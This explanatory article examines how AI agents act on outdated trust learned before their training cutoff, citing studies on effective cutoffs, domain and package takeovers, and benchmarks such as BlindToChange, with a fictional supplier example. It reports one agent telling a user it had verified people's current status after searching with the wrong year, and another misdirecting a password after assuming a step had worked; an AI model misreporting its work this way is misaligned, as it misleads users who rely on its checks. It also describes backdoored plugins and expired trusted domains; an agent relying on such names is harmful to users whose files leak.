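# How AI agents should treat outdated beliefs about trusted organizations, domains, software and people

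## How a training cutoff leaves a model with outdated trust

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching the web, installing software, sending files and writing messages. Much of what the agent needs to know comes from the model's training, where the model learns facts about companies, websites, software packages and people, and a sense of which of them are reliable. The training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, which the developer usually states. People then use the model for months or years. In that time a company may change hands, an official may leave office, or a stranger may buy a web domain that its owner let lapse.

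A stale belief was true when the model learned it but is no longer true. The stale beliefs that matter here are about trusted entities, meaning the organizations, domains, packages, people and APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of calls that let one program use another) that a model relies on because of their past record.

How much outdated training data harms a model depends heavily on the subject. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on data from one period and tested it on data from another. Over five years, its score for guessing a politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points, while its score for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review fell by as little as 1 point.

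### How a model learns whom to trust

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Each error slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model learns facts through these changes, without anyone entering them individually. If documents keep mentioning a company together with its product, the weights come to link the two.

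Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, studied this process by training 12 small models on English Wikipedia after labelling the people, places and organizations in the text. The number of passages that mentioned both a subject and the right answer predicted a model's success on a question better than the popularity of the subject's page did. They then tried to override what one of the models had learned by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and having the model complete the same sentence. Early in training, it gave the false answer in 58 to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the data, pairs that had often appeared together had become hard to override, while pairs that had rarely appeared together stayed easier to override. The largest of the 12 models had only a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply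 to current systems.

Models learn the reputations of sources as well as facts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers and product offers that had equivalent content but different source names. Several models strongly and predictably favoured certain sources, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. The preferences also suited the subject fairly well. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time for computer vision.

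Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found the same habit in agents that run their own searches. They also created it by training three models on choices between shops with invented names, where one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then picked that shop in 70 to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. When a real listing omitted a price, agents filled it in from memory, reasoning that a favoured shop is usually cheap. An agent could fill in other missing details the same way, including who now runs the shop.

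### Why the beliefs stop changing, and what search adds

Once training ends, a model's weights stay the same until the developer releases another version. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that major updates are rare because further training is often impractical for large models and can damage what a model already knows. In one of its tests, Llama 3.1, whose knowledge ends around October 2023, was asked whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model answered from older, laxer American standards with no caveat, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

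A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date up to which it knows that subject, and it is often earlier than the stated cutoff. Knowledge age is the time between the effective cutoff and when the agent acts.

Search and other tools provide newer information by adding text to the model's context, the material it reads while working on a request. The model's weights do not change, so the old belief remains and competes with the new text. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a model that often repeats an outdated fact even though the correction is in the same context.

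Older and newer facts can also conflict within a model's weights, because training text spans many years. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government, chief executives and football coaches. Each model rated the former holder as the more likely answer in slightly more than half of all cases, often because it had not learned who the successor was. Among the cases where a model demonstrably could produce the newer name, it still rated the older one as more likely in 4 to 10%. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024, who...") recovered the newer name in 61 to 81% of those conflicts. An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence about what the model's training text contained.

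### A name, its reputation and its controller

The trust described so far attaches to the name of a company, domain or package. The name has a reputation, which is what people and models have come to expect of it. It also has a controller, meaning whoever can now publish, answer or act under that name, whether or not they built its reputation. A model relies on the reputation it learned in training, even though its requests go to the current controller.

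The link between name and reputation can be superficial. One model Khan and colleagues tested preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that showed the service's name, but in only 53% of those that showed its X handle. They warn that an impostor could exploit models' tendency to extend a preference to similar-looking names.

Economists had described long before how a name can pass to a new owner. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers cannot see when the name changes hands. In that market, names are worth buying, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues (2016) called the trust a person inherits by registering someone else's expired domain "residual trust", and found criminals exploiting it.

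A domain's new owner can also inherit trust from other systems. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) examine Maven Central, a public repository of Java software. It lets a publisher use a family of package names after proving control of the matching domain, and does not revoke that right when the domain lapses. The researchers found that about 15% of these families had outlasted the domain ownership that created them. A stranger who registers a lapsed domain can claim the right to publish under its package names, so new releases appear under the same name as years of trusted ones.

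### Four kinds of change

In the simplest case, a fact changes after the cutoff. John Ternus replaced Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple on 1 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). A model with a January 2026 cutoff will still name Cook as chief executive unless it looks up the current one. Apple is the same company under the same control, and Cook stayed on as executive chairman, so a letter addressed to him would reach Apple but not its chief executive.

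A transfer is a change of controller through sale, merger, expiry or re-registration. Austin Ginder, who looks after WordPress sites for clients, reconstructed one in anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*. A small team had built more than 30 plugins (website add-ons) over about a decade. Revenue fell, and in early 2025 they sold the business through an online marketplace for a six-figure sum. The buyer's first code change, in August 2025, added a backdoor, accompanied by a note about checking compatibility. The backdoor was inactive until April 2026, when it began inserting spam into customers' sites. The plugins had kept their names, and WordPress.org has no system for telling users about a change of control.

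A more recent cutoff would not have helped much here. The sale and the backdoor came before January 2026, but nobody caught the backdoor until April. Training data up to January would have covered the years when the plugins were trustworthy and contained no warning about the backdoor.

Transfers are common, and many are harmless. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* reports an estimate by the security firm Infoblox that buyers re-registered tens of thousands of used domain names a day in the first half of 2026. Some then served phishing or malware. In *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, Deb (2012) responds to the earlier economic theory with a model in which customers see that a well-regarded name has been sold and reasonably continue to trust it. A transfer is a reason to ask who the new controller is, but it does not prove anything about their intentions.

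In a compromise, an outsider uses a name that still belongs to its rightful owner. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* reports that, in the same week the plugin backdoor came to light, attackers got into the update system of another WordPress product, Smart Slider 3 Pro, which had more than 800,000 installations. The hijack of the JavaScript library axios was also a compromise. Ownership records are little help here because they still show the right owner. But the owner can recover the name and publish a clean version, and the old trust may then be reasonable again.

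The fourth kind is a change of conduct under the same owner. For example, a file-conversion service that used to delete customers' documents within an hour might rewrite its terms so that it can keep them. The company, domain and staff would all still match the model's training data, so an agent could discover the change only by reading the current terms, not by checking the service's identity.

Models sometimes invent a plausible address or package name that nobody has ever used. This is a different problem from outdated trust. The agent has to check whether the supplier ever used the name, and looking for changes since the cutoff doesn't help because the name was never right. Finding that the name exists today isn't enough either, because a stranger can register an invented name afterwards.

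### An example: the remembered supplier

Velmar Components is a fictional maker of machine parts. In December 2026, an engineer at one of its customers asks an agent to install Velmar's client library (a package that handles calls to the company's API), use it to send confidential drawings for a quotation, and write to Joan Pell, the account manager, to say they have been sent. The agent recalls the package, the API's address and Pell's name from its model's training data, which has a stated cutoff of January 2026. Going by that cutoff, the information is about eleven months old, and it may be older.

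| Step | What the agent takes for granted | What may have happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Install the client library | The remembered package is Velmar's current one; Velmar's staff publish it; the newest release is theirs | Velmar replaced the package; someone else acquired the right to publish it; an intruder added a bad release |
| Send the drawings to the API | The API exists and accepts the same calls; its domain belongs to Velmar; Velmar treats customers' files as it used to | Velmar withdrew the API; the domain lapsed and a stranger registered it; a new owner, or the old one, changed the terms |
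| Write to Joan Pell | She works at Velmar and handles this account; her address reaches her and nobody else | She left or changed jobs; a colleague, or a stranger, now reads her mail |

The engineer mentioned none of these assumptions. They also depend on one another. If Velmar let its domain lapse, whoever registered it could receive both the drawings and the message to Pell, and could also publish the library if the repository works like Maven Central. Researchers once bought an expired domain that Salesforce's agent software still trusted. The consequences of a wrong assumption also vary. A message to someone who has left may only go unanswered, but a malicious package can run code on the engineer's machine, and drawings sent to a stranger can't be recalled.

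### Two opposite errors

Even with a search tool, the agent can act on an outdated belief, because it may see no reason to search. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked a Gemini model with web search whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy was open, and it correctly found that the museum was closed until October 2027. When asked for a Normandy itinerary, the same model included the museum without checking whether it was open. The Velmar request is like the itinerary request because it calls for a delivery without raising the question of who owns the domain.

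The agent can also reject or repeatedly check a belief that is still sound. If it treats everything it remembers about Velmar as suspect, it may refuse a good package, interrupt the engineer with questions, or spend more effort on checks than on the task. Most old trust is still sound. In the Maven Central figures from Valapu and colleagues, the domain ownership behind roughly 85% of the package families had not lapsed.

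Newer text can also be less accurate than memory, so an agent that drops its beliefs whenever it reads something newer is easy to mislead. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* found that a model adopted a false update nearly as readily as a true one if the update specified which question it applied to.

One model can make both errors, keeping outdated beliefs and giving up correct ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes tests in which language models read text that contradicted what they had learned. The models were less likely to change their answers about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change, which is the reverse of what an agent needs. An agent with that tendency might keep writing to Joan Pell after reading that she had left, yet believe a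 web page that gave the wrong year for Velmar's founding.

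## Working out how old the model's knowledge is

To estimate how old its knowledge of Velmar is, the agent needs today's date, which has to come from the system around the model, and the effective cutoff for Velmar. It can estimate that cutoff by taking the developer's stated cutoff and moving it earlier to allow for thin coverage.

### Getting today's date

A model can't get the current date from its weights. It usually gets the date from the system prompt, a block of text that it reads before the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Dating the Model* that chat templates (the code that formats a model's input) and some companies' servers add the current date to this prompt without the user seeing it.

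The inserted date is sometimes wrong. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the templates of six open models. Five read the clock of the machine they run on, but the one for Llama 3.1 gives 26 July 2024 unless someone sets another date. A badly configured machine may report 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000. The agent can catch some of these errors by checking that the date is no earlier than the model's cutoff or the newest email or file it can see. Llama 3.1's default date passes the first check because the model's knowledge ends in 2023, so only an email or file from after 26 July 2024 would reveal the error. An agent that can run commands should get the date from the operating system, and check it again if the task lasts for days.

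When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the date in the prompt, accuracy on mathematics problems differed by up to 14 percentage points between the best and worst dates of 2024, and no date was consistently better. They advise people who run benchmarks to remove the date or use the same one throughout. An agent that deals with real organizations needs the date, so whoever tests the agent should record the date with each result.

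### Correcting the stated cutoff

Anthropic publishes both a training cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for its recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are in June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data.

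Training data contains relatively little about its final months because people keep writing about events for years. Data that ends in January includes only the first few weeks of what people will eventually write about December. New collections of web pages also contain a lot of old text, which Pęzik and colleagues mention as one reason earlier researchers found effective cutoffs well before the stated ones.

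Obscure subjects need a larger correction. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on these changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 named the right new province for all 29 provinces absorbed into others, but the right new ward only 40% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Some smaller or cheaper models knew the new province for 68 to 84% of the affected wards, but the new ward for at most 4%. The province and ward changes took effect on the same day, so the models' ignorance of the wards has more to do with how little text mentions them than with when their training data ended.

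No published formula converts a model's stated cutoff into an effective one for a small company. A practical substitute is the date of the newest thing the model remembers about the subject, such as a software release or a news item. This tends to give too early a date, since the company may have done nothing noteworthy afterwards. The table applies the method to Velmar. The dates in its last two rows are invented, and the second row uses Claude Haiku 4.5's five-month gap as a sample correction.

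| What the agent relies on | Basis for the estimate | Effective cutoff | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major news | Stated cutoff, uncorrected | January 2026 | 11 months |
| Well-known companies and software | Stated cutoff less five months | August 2025 | 16 months |
| Velmar's client library | Newest release the model remembers | March 2025 | 21 months |
| Joan Pell's job | Newest mention, a trade-fair notice | October 2024 | 26 months |

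The agent's knowledge of Pell is more than twice as old as the stated cutoff suggests. These estimates are rough, but the agent only needs to know whether its information is a few weeks, a year or several years old.

### Why stated and self-reported cutoffs mislead

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the date may cover only the main body of training text, while later material, such as users' ratings of answers, adds a little newer information. In one possible example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met that year, but correctly named 15 November once the system prompt gave its cutoff as November. The researchers concede that it may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit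 in October. A model that knows about one event after its cutoff may still know very little else from that period.

The date a model gives for its own cutoff is even less reliable. Pęzik and colleagues compared the cutoff dates developers gave with the dates the models gave and the dates measured by their test, LLMLagBench.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured by LLMLagBench |
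|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |

All three models placed their cutoff earlier than the developer did. An agent that believes such an answer will overestimate the age of its knowledge and check too much. An agent that relies on the developer's date risks the opposite error. With GPT-OSS-120B, it would take its knowledge of the news to be ten months more recent than the test found.

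### How LLMLagBench locates a cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They picked 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. Each question is about a fact that nobody could have known before the news broke, such as the date an actor died. A language model marks every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then searches the marks in date order for abrupt drops in the average, and the number of drops doesn't have to be set in advance. The researchers also count refusals, because developers train some models to decline questions about events after the declared cutoff, which can hide knowledge those models have.

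Some models' scores drop sharply once, while others' drop several times. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers train such models in stages, first on a large body of text with an early cutoff and later on smaller amounts of newer text.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this. At least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine finished a training stage then. They may have used the same collection of web text, or the questions may become harder from that point. The final drop is therefore the safer guide to where a model's knowledge ends.

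Even that date applies only to prominent news. The questions come from eleven British and American outlets, and on average ten outlets had covered each story, so Velmar would not appear in such a test.

### Estimating the date without a clock

Sometimes an agent has no access to the current date, for instance when a developer calls the model directly and leaves the system prompt empty. It should not assume that its training data ended this month, because the model is released some months after the cutoff and people use it for a year or more after that.

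Suppose the Velmar agent knows only that its cutoff is January 2026. Claude Fable 5 has the same cutoff, and Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and promises not to retire it before 9 June 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. A request to such a model could arrive from about four months to at least sixteen months after the cutoff. If requests are spread evenly over that period, the average one arrives around 9 December 2026, a little over ten months after the cutoff, which is almost exactly right in this example.

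The gap between a model's cutoff and its release varies and has been shrinking, as Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out ten months after its cutoff, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after the end of June 2026. The time a model stays in use after release matters more and has no fixed end, so the agent should lean towards a later date. It should guess later still if it inferred its cutoff from its own memory, because its training data contains little about the final months, which makes the cutoff seem earlier than it was. If someone asks what year it is, "probably late 2026, possibly 2027" is a better answer than "January 2026" or a refusal to guess.

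### Newer knowledge that the model does not use

An effective cutoff shows how far a model's knowledge extends, but the model may still give answers that were correct at an earlier time. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) reports this in Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022. The researchers built about 20,000 questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared Llama 2's answers with the correct answers for each year, and the best match was 2019. They suspected that the training text contained less about recent years.

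Llama 2 did have some of the newer knowledge. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, improved its score on the answers for 2022 by up to 62%. The researchers chose training questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, so that the training would bring out existing knowledge instead of adding to it. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions. Fine-tuning towards 2010 also worked, raising the score for that year to 2.8 times its original level.

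### Two versions of the present year in one model

A model can state the right year while the rest of its language implies a different one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the stated year and the implied year.

Their first test uses verb tense. The researchers give a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compare how likely it is to continue with "was" or "were" and with "is", "are" or "will". They repeat this for each year in a range. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones. In 13 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), that year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years.

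In their second test, the researchers asked models for the current year directly, using ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year". Base models gave scattered answers. After training on example conversations, the models settled on a single year, which matched the end of that training data. When the researchers shifted every year in the example conversations by a fixed number, the stated year shifted by almost exactly the same number. A model's statements about the present therefore depend heavily on the dates in a fairly small set of examples.

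They then tried three ways of moving both years to a chosen target, mostly on OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters:

- **A date in the system prompt.** They first trained one version of the model on prompts that contained a date, then tried 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Without the special training the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The implied year never left the range from 2019 to 2030.
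- **Fine-tuning on shifted years.** The stated year followed the target in all eight models they trained, give or take a year. The implied year matched exactly in one, and came within three years in two others whose targets were 2017 and 2041. For a target of 2223 it stayed at 2022.
- **Editing the weights directly.** One edit moved the stated year to each of eight targets and left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. A different edit brought the implied year to within six years of every target and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Neither edit changed both.

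The researchers traced the models' internal computations and found a likely reason. The verb-tense answer depends on the year in the sentence, through a process that resembles recalling a fact. They found no consistent process for the direct question.

These were small open models, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers also tried dated prompts on newer models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest Qwen 3.5 model stated the right year every time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 53% of cases, and every other model's did so in under 40%. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from deciding whether to trust a web domain. Still, the study shows that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence that the date has affected anything else the model does.

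### What changes when an agent is told the date

Phan and Nguyen provide evidence from much larger models. At least 20 of their 67 models knew about the Vietnamese reform. When asked which province an old address was in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. The researchers then put the current date in the system prompt and turned off reasoning (the text a model writes to itself before answering). Ten of the twelve models tested this way still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of addresses.

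The wording and position of the date made a large difference. Starting the question with "as of" and the date reduced outdated answers in all eight models, and eliminated them in seven of the eight when reasoning was on. Offering a tool that returns the date did little. With reasoning off, five of six models never used it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

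These results come from single runs on 80 addresses, and Phan and Nguyen planned the date experiments after seeing their first results. Someone who types an old address may also want the old province, so they tested wards by their new names. Two Claude models then usually put the new province first, which suggests that they had been reading the old addresses literally. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform, so a literal reading can't explain its errors.

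The easiest improvement for someone building an agent is to put the date in the question itself and leave reasoning on. "As of December 2026, who handles this customer's account at Velmar?" works better than a date at the top of the system prompt. Stating the age of the model's knowledge also helps, because the model then doesn't have to work it out. Adding a date can also make a model assume changes that didn't happen. It led Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to move wards that had not changed province into a neighbouring one. A date can only bring out what the model has already learned. If Joan Pell left Velmar in May 2026, a model with a January cutoff can't supply her successor's name, however the question is worded.

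### What tests of temporal reasoning measure

Many benchmarks test how models handle time, but few test whether a model questions an old fact. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces a benchmark on clock changes, time zones and the international date line, and describes older benchmarks such as TimeDial and Test of Time as tests of common sense and the logic of events. After fine-tuning, four open models got 75 to 87% of its computer-generated questions exactly right, but the skill carried over poorly to a second set. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on date arithmetic and time-zone problems in five languages. Accuracy fell sharply for less common languages and calendars. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* that such benchmarks largely reward models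 for remembering how time usually works.

Two other benchmarks come closer to the agent's problem. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to reason as of an earlier date, for example to predict Meta's share price a year ahead from September 2022. Here too, the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often used knowledge of later events despite the date in the prompt. In evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark that Phan and Nguyen describe, models often chose the current answer from a list of options but gave an outdated one when they had to answer in their own words, as an agent does when it writes a message or a command.

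A model that can calculate the time between two dates may still not doubt an old fact, because it must first notice that the fact has a date. For example, an agent could correctly work out that eleven months separate January from December and still send drawings to the address it remembers, without considering that the address may have changed.

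## Noticing assumptions that the request does not mention

A recommendation of a conference speaker depends on the person being alive, just as the Normandy itinerary depended on the museum being open, and neither assumption is mentioned in the request. A question such as "Is Tony Hoare alive?" is different because it is almost a search query already.

Hoare, a British computer scientist, died on 5 March 2026. Suppose a user asks which veteran British computer scientists could write the foreword to a book about design flaws in early programming languages. Hoare is an obvious choice for a model whose training data ends in January. The agent would probably search for critics of early languages and could find plenty about Hoare without learning of his death.

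*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) distinguishes direct probes, which ask about a change outright, from indirect probes, which are requests whose right answer depends on a change they never mention. In the paper's example, a model has learned that the clothing chain H&M left Russia but still recommends its shops in Moscow. Li and Goyal further trained two small models on invented news stories, and with every standard training method they tried, the models answered at most 2% of the indirect probes correctly. A model therefore has to connect a change to the request as well as know about it.

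### How BlindToChange works

Phukan and colleagues built BlindToChange (October 2026) to test agents that can search the live web. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from official posts between February and June 2026. These events came after every training cutoff the developers had reported, although four of the eight had reported none.

For each event, a language model wrote five requests that asked for recommendations without naming the person. The requests based on deaths called for someone to do a future task, such as sitting on a jury for young film-makers. The requests based on tenures called for powers that only the current office-holder has. One asked which mayors of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities, a few months after Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris.

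Because an agent might leave the person out by chance, the researchers ran each request three times with search turned off and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time. If the same model then left the person out with search on, it had probably found the change. The researchers filtered the requests separately for each model and used up to 200 per category. They also wrote a direct probe for each request, such as "Is Nathalie Baye, the French actress, alive?" Another language model marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on at least 98.5% of a sample.

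The filter kept only requests where the model reliably goes wrong without a search: 3,092 of the 10,390 death requests for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 530 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The scores therefore overstate how often an agent would recommend a dead person in ordinary use.

### How often the agents missed the change

The researchers tested each model at low and high reasoning effort. For every model except Gemini, low effort meant no reasoning before the answer. They tested models with the provider's own search tool, where there was one, and with a shared set-up that gave all eight models the same search engine and instructions.

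When models used their providers' own search, they were less accurate on indirect probes about deaths than on direct ones, by a median of 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For tenures, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six models tested this way.

| Model | Deaths, direct, high effort | Deaths, indirect, low effort | Deaths, indirect, high effort | Tenures, indirect, high effort |
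|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 57.5 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 30.0 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 69.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 58.5 | 64.5 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 72.2 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 did best in both categories and MiMo-V2.5-Pro did worst. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, ran only in the shared set-up, where they answered 84.0% and 78.5% of the indirect death probes correctly at high effort.

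Each model had its own set of requests, so these scores are not strictly comparable. The researchers therefore gave five of the models the same 200 death requests in the shared set-up. GPT-5.4 again came first at high effort, with 90.5%, but last at low effort, with 26.0%. Kimi K2.6 scored about 79% at both levels.

All eight models came out between February and May 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. The events come from Wikidata, so a developer can rebuild the benchmark with later events and run it on a newer model.

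### Where the searches went wrong

The shared set-up recorded every search, which let Phukan and colleagues sort the failures into four types.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent read about the change and ignored it | GLM-5.1 found a report that the American football player Craig Morton had died, then suggested him to lead a museum's selection process |
| It asked about the change but did not find it | DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for whether the hot-rod pioneer Ed Iskenderian was "alive 2025", read about his 104th birthday and recommended him; he had died in February 2026 |
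| It searched for something that might have revealed the change | DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for whether the film-maker Alexander Kluge was "still active", found that his production company was, and recommended him |
| None of its searches could have revealed the change, or it made none | Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes and recommended commissioning a new one; Hockney had died in June 2026 |

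The last type made up at least 75% of failures on deaths in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level. Failures on tenures were spread more evenly across the four types, and the last two together accounted for a median of half. The researchers suspect that models check office-holders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

Claude Opus 4.7's results show how much an agent's accuracy depends on whether it searches at all. In the shared set-up, it made no search for 68% of the death requests at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it made at least two searches, it answered 79% correctly at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the other models. The requests that prompted it to search may have been easier, so these figures do not prove that forcing a search would help as much.

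More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search. On deaths, moving from low to high reasoning effort cut failures of the last type by 28.9 points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. On tenures, it cut those failures by 9.1 points and raised accuracy by 9.4. No other type of failure changed by more than 5 points for any model.

The instructions in the shared set-up included the current date and the model's cutoff, and told the model to search whenever a fact might have changed since that cutoff. The median gap on deaths was still 21.8 points at high effort. An agent can follow such an instruction only for facts it notices it is relying on. Even then, it may not use the date properly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro put 2025 in its query about Iskenderian, although its instructions gave a date in 2026, and then told the user it had verified everyone's current status.

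Agents also miss unstated requirements that have nothing to do with recent events. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks, such as deleting old documents to free up space. Each task had a requirement that the user did not mention but the agent could discover by looking around, for example by finding that some files had no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. A common mistake was acting on the first information available without looking further. *MapSatisfyBench* (Phukan et al., 2026) found a similar result in map assistants, which rarely called the tool that would have supplied the missing information.

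Extra reasoning helped much less on the iPhone tasks. In later scores on the same test, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 27.3% normally and 25.9% at its highest reasoning setting, a difference well within the margin of error. The same model improved from 35.5% to 94.5% on BlindToChange's death requests in the shared set-up. This may be because asking whether the person is alive is enough for every death request, while each iPhone task has a different hidden requirement. The Velmar request is more like the iPhone tasks, because beliefs about a package, a domain and an account manager can each become outdated in a different way.

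### Listing what a draft depends on

An agent is more likely to notice such assumptions if it has to write them down before acting. It can do so in four steps:

1. Draft the whole answer or plan, including every name, address and command, without sending or running anything.
2. For each of these items, write down what must be true today for it to work.
3. Mark whether each belief comes from the user, from something the agent has read during the task, or from training alone.
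4. Pass on the beliefs that rest on training alone, with their age and the consequences if they are wrong, so that the agent or its operator can decide which to check.

The draft has to come before the list of assumptions because the request may not mention the outdated item. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) describes a prompt that lists the facts needed to solve a problem before the model attempts it, and labels each one as given, inferred or missing. The labels are useful here, but a list made before the draft could not include "Tony Hoare is alive", because the model has not yet chosen Hoare.

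*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool for programmers that has a language model examine code it has just written and list the assumptions in it. An assumption counts if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but produced meaningfully different code. The model must also name a realistic alternative to each assumption.

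The alternative to a belief about trust should be a specific way it could have become false, such as "someone else now owns this domain". An entry like "Velmar is reliable" has no such alternative because it is too vague to check, so the agent should replace it with narrower claims about who owns the domain and who publishes the package.

The next table shows the list for the Velmar request. The ages come from the earlier estimates, assuming the agent learned the API's address and Velmar's product range from the same material as the client library.

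| Item in the draft | What must be true now | Where the belief comes from | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to install the client library | This is still Velmar's package, and only Velmar's staff can publish it | Training, 21 months old | A stranger's code may run on the engineer's machine |
| Address of the API | Velmar owns the domain and still keeps customers' files private | Training, 21 months old | Outsiders may get the drawings |
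| Request for a quotation | Velmar still makes this kind of part | Training, 21 months old | The engineer waits for a quotation that never comes |
| Message to Joan Pell | She works at Velmar, handles this account and still uses this address | Training, 26 months old | Nobody answers, or the wrong person reads it |
| Attached drawings | These are the files the engineer wants to send | The engineer's folder, read today | Velmar quotes for the wrong part |

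The agent passes on the first four rows. The last one could also be wrong, but it doesn't come from the agent's training, so the agent can settle it by looking at the folder or asking the engineer. The third row is easy to miss because no name or address in the draft points to it, so the agent finds it only by asking what the quotation depends on.

The agent should update its list of assumptions before each step that it cannot undo, because the situation may have changed during the task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send new passwords to two colleagues. It failed to switch conversations after messaging the first colleague, but assumed that the switch had worked and sent the second colleague's password to the first.

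Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on outdated beliefs, but the closest evidence suggests that the lists will have gaps. Wu compared the assumptions that models listed for 180 programming tasks with 676 that annotators had recorded. On the stricter of two measures, the best set-up had an F1 score of 0.66 out of 1. A model would score about that if, for example, it found two thirds of the recorded assumptions and a third of its entries were wrong.

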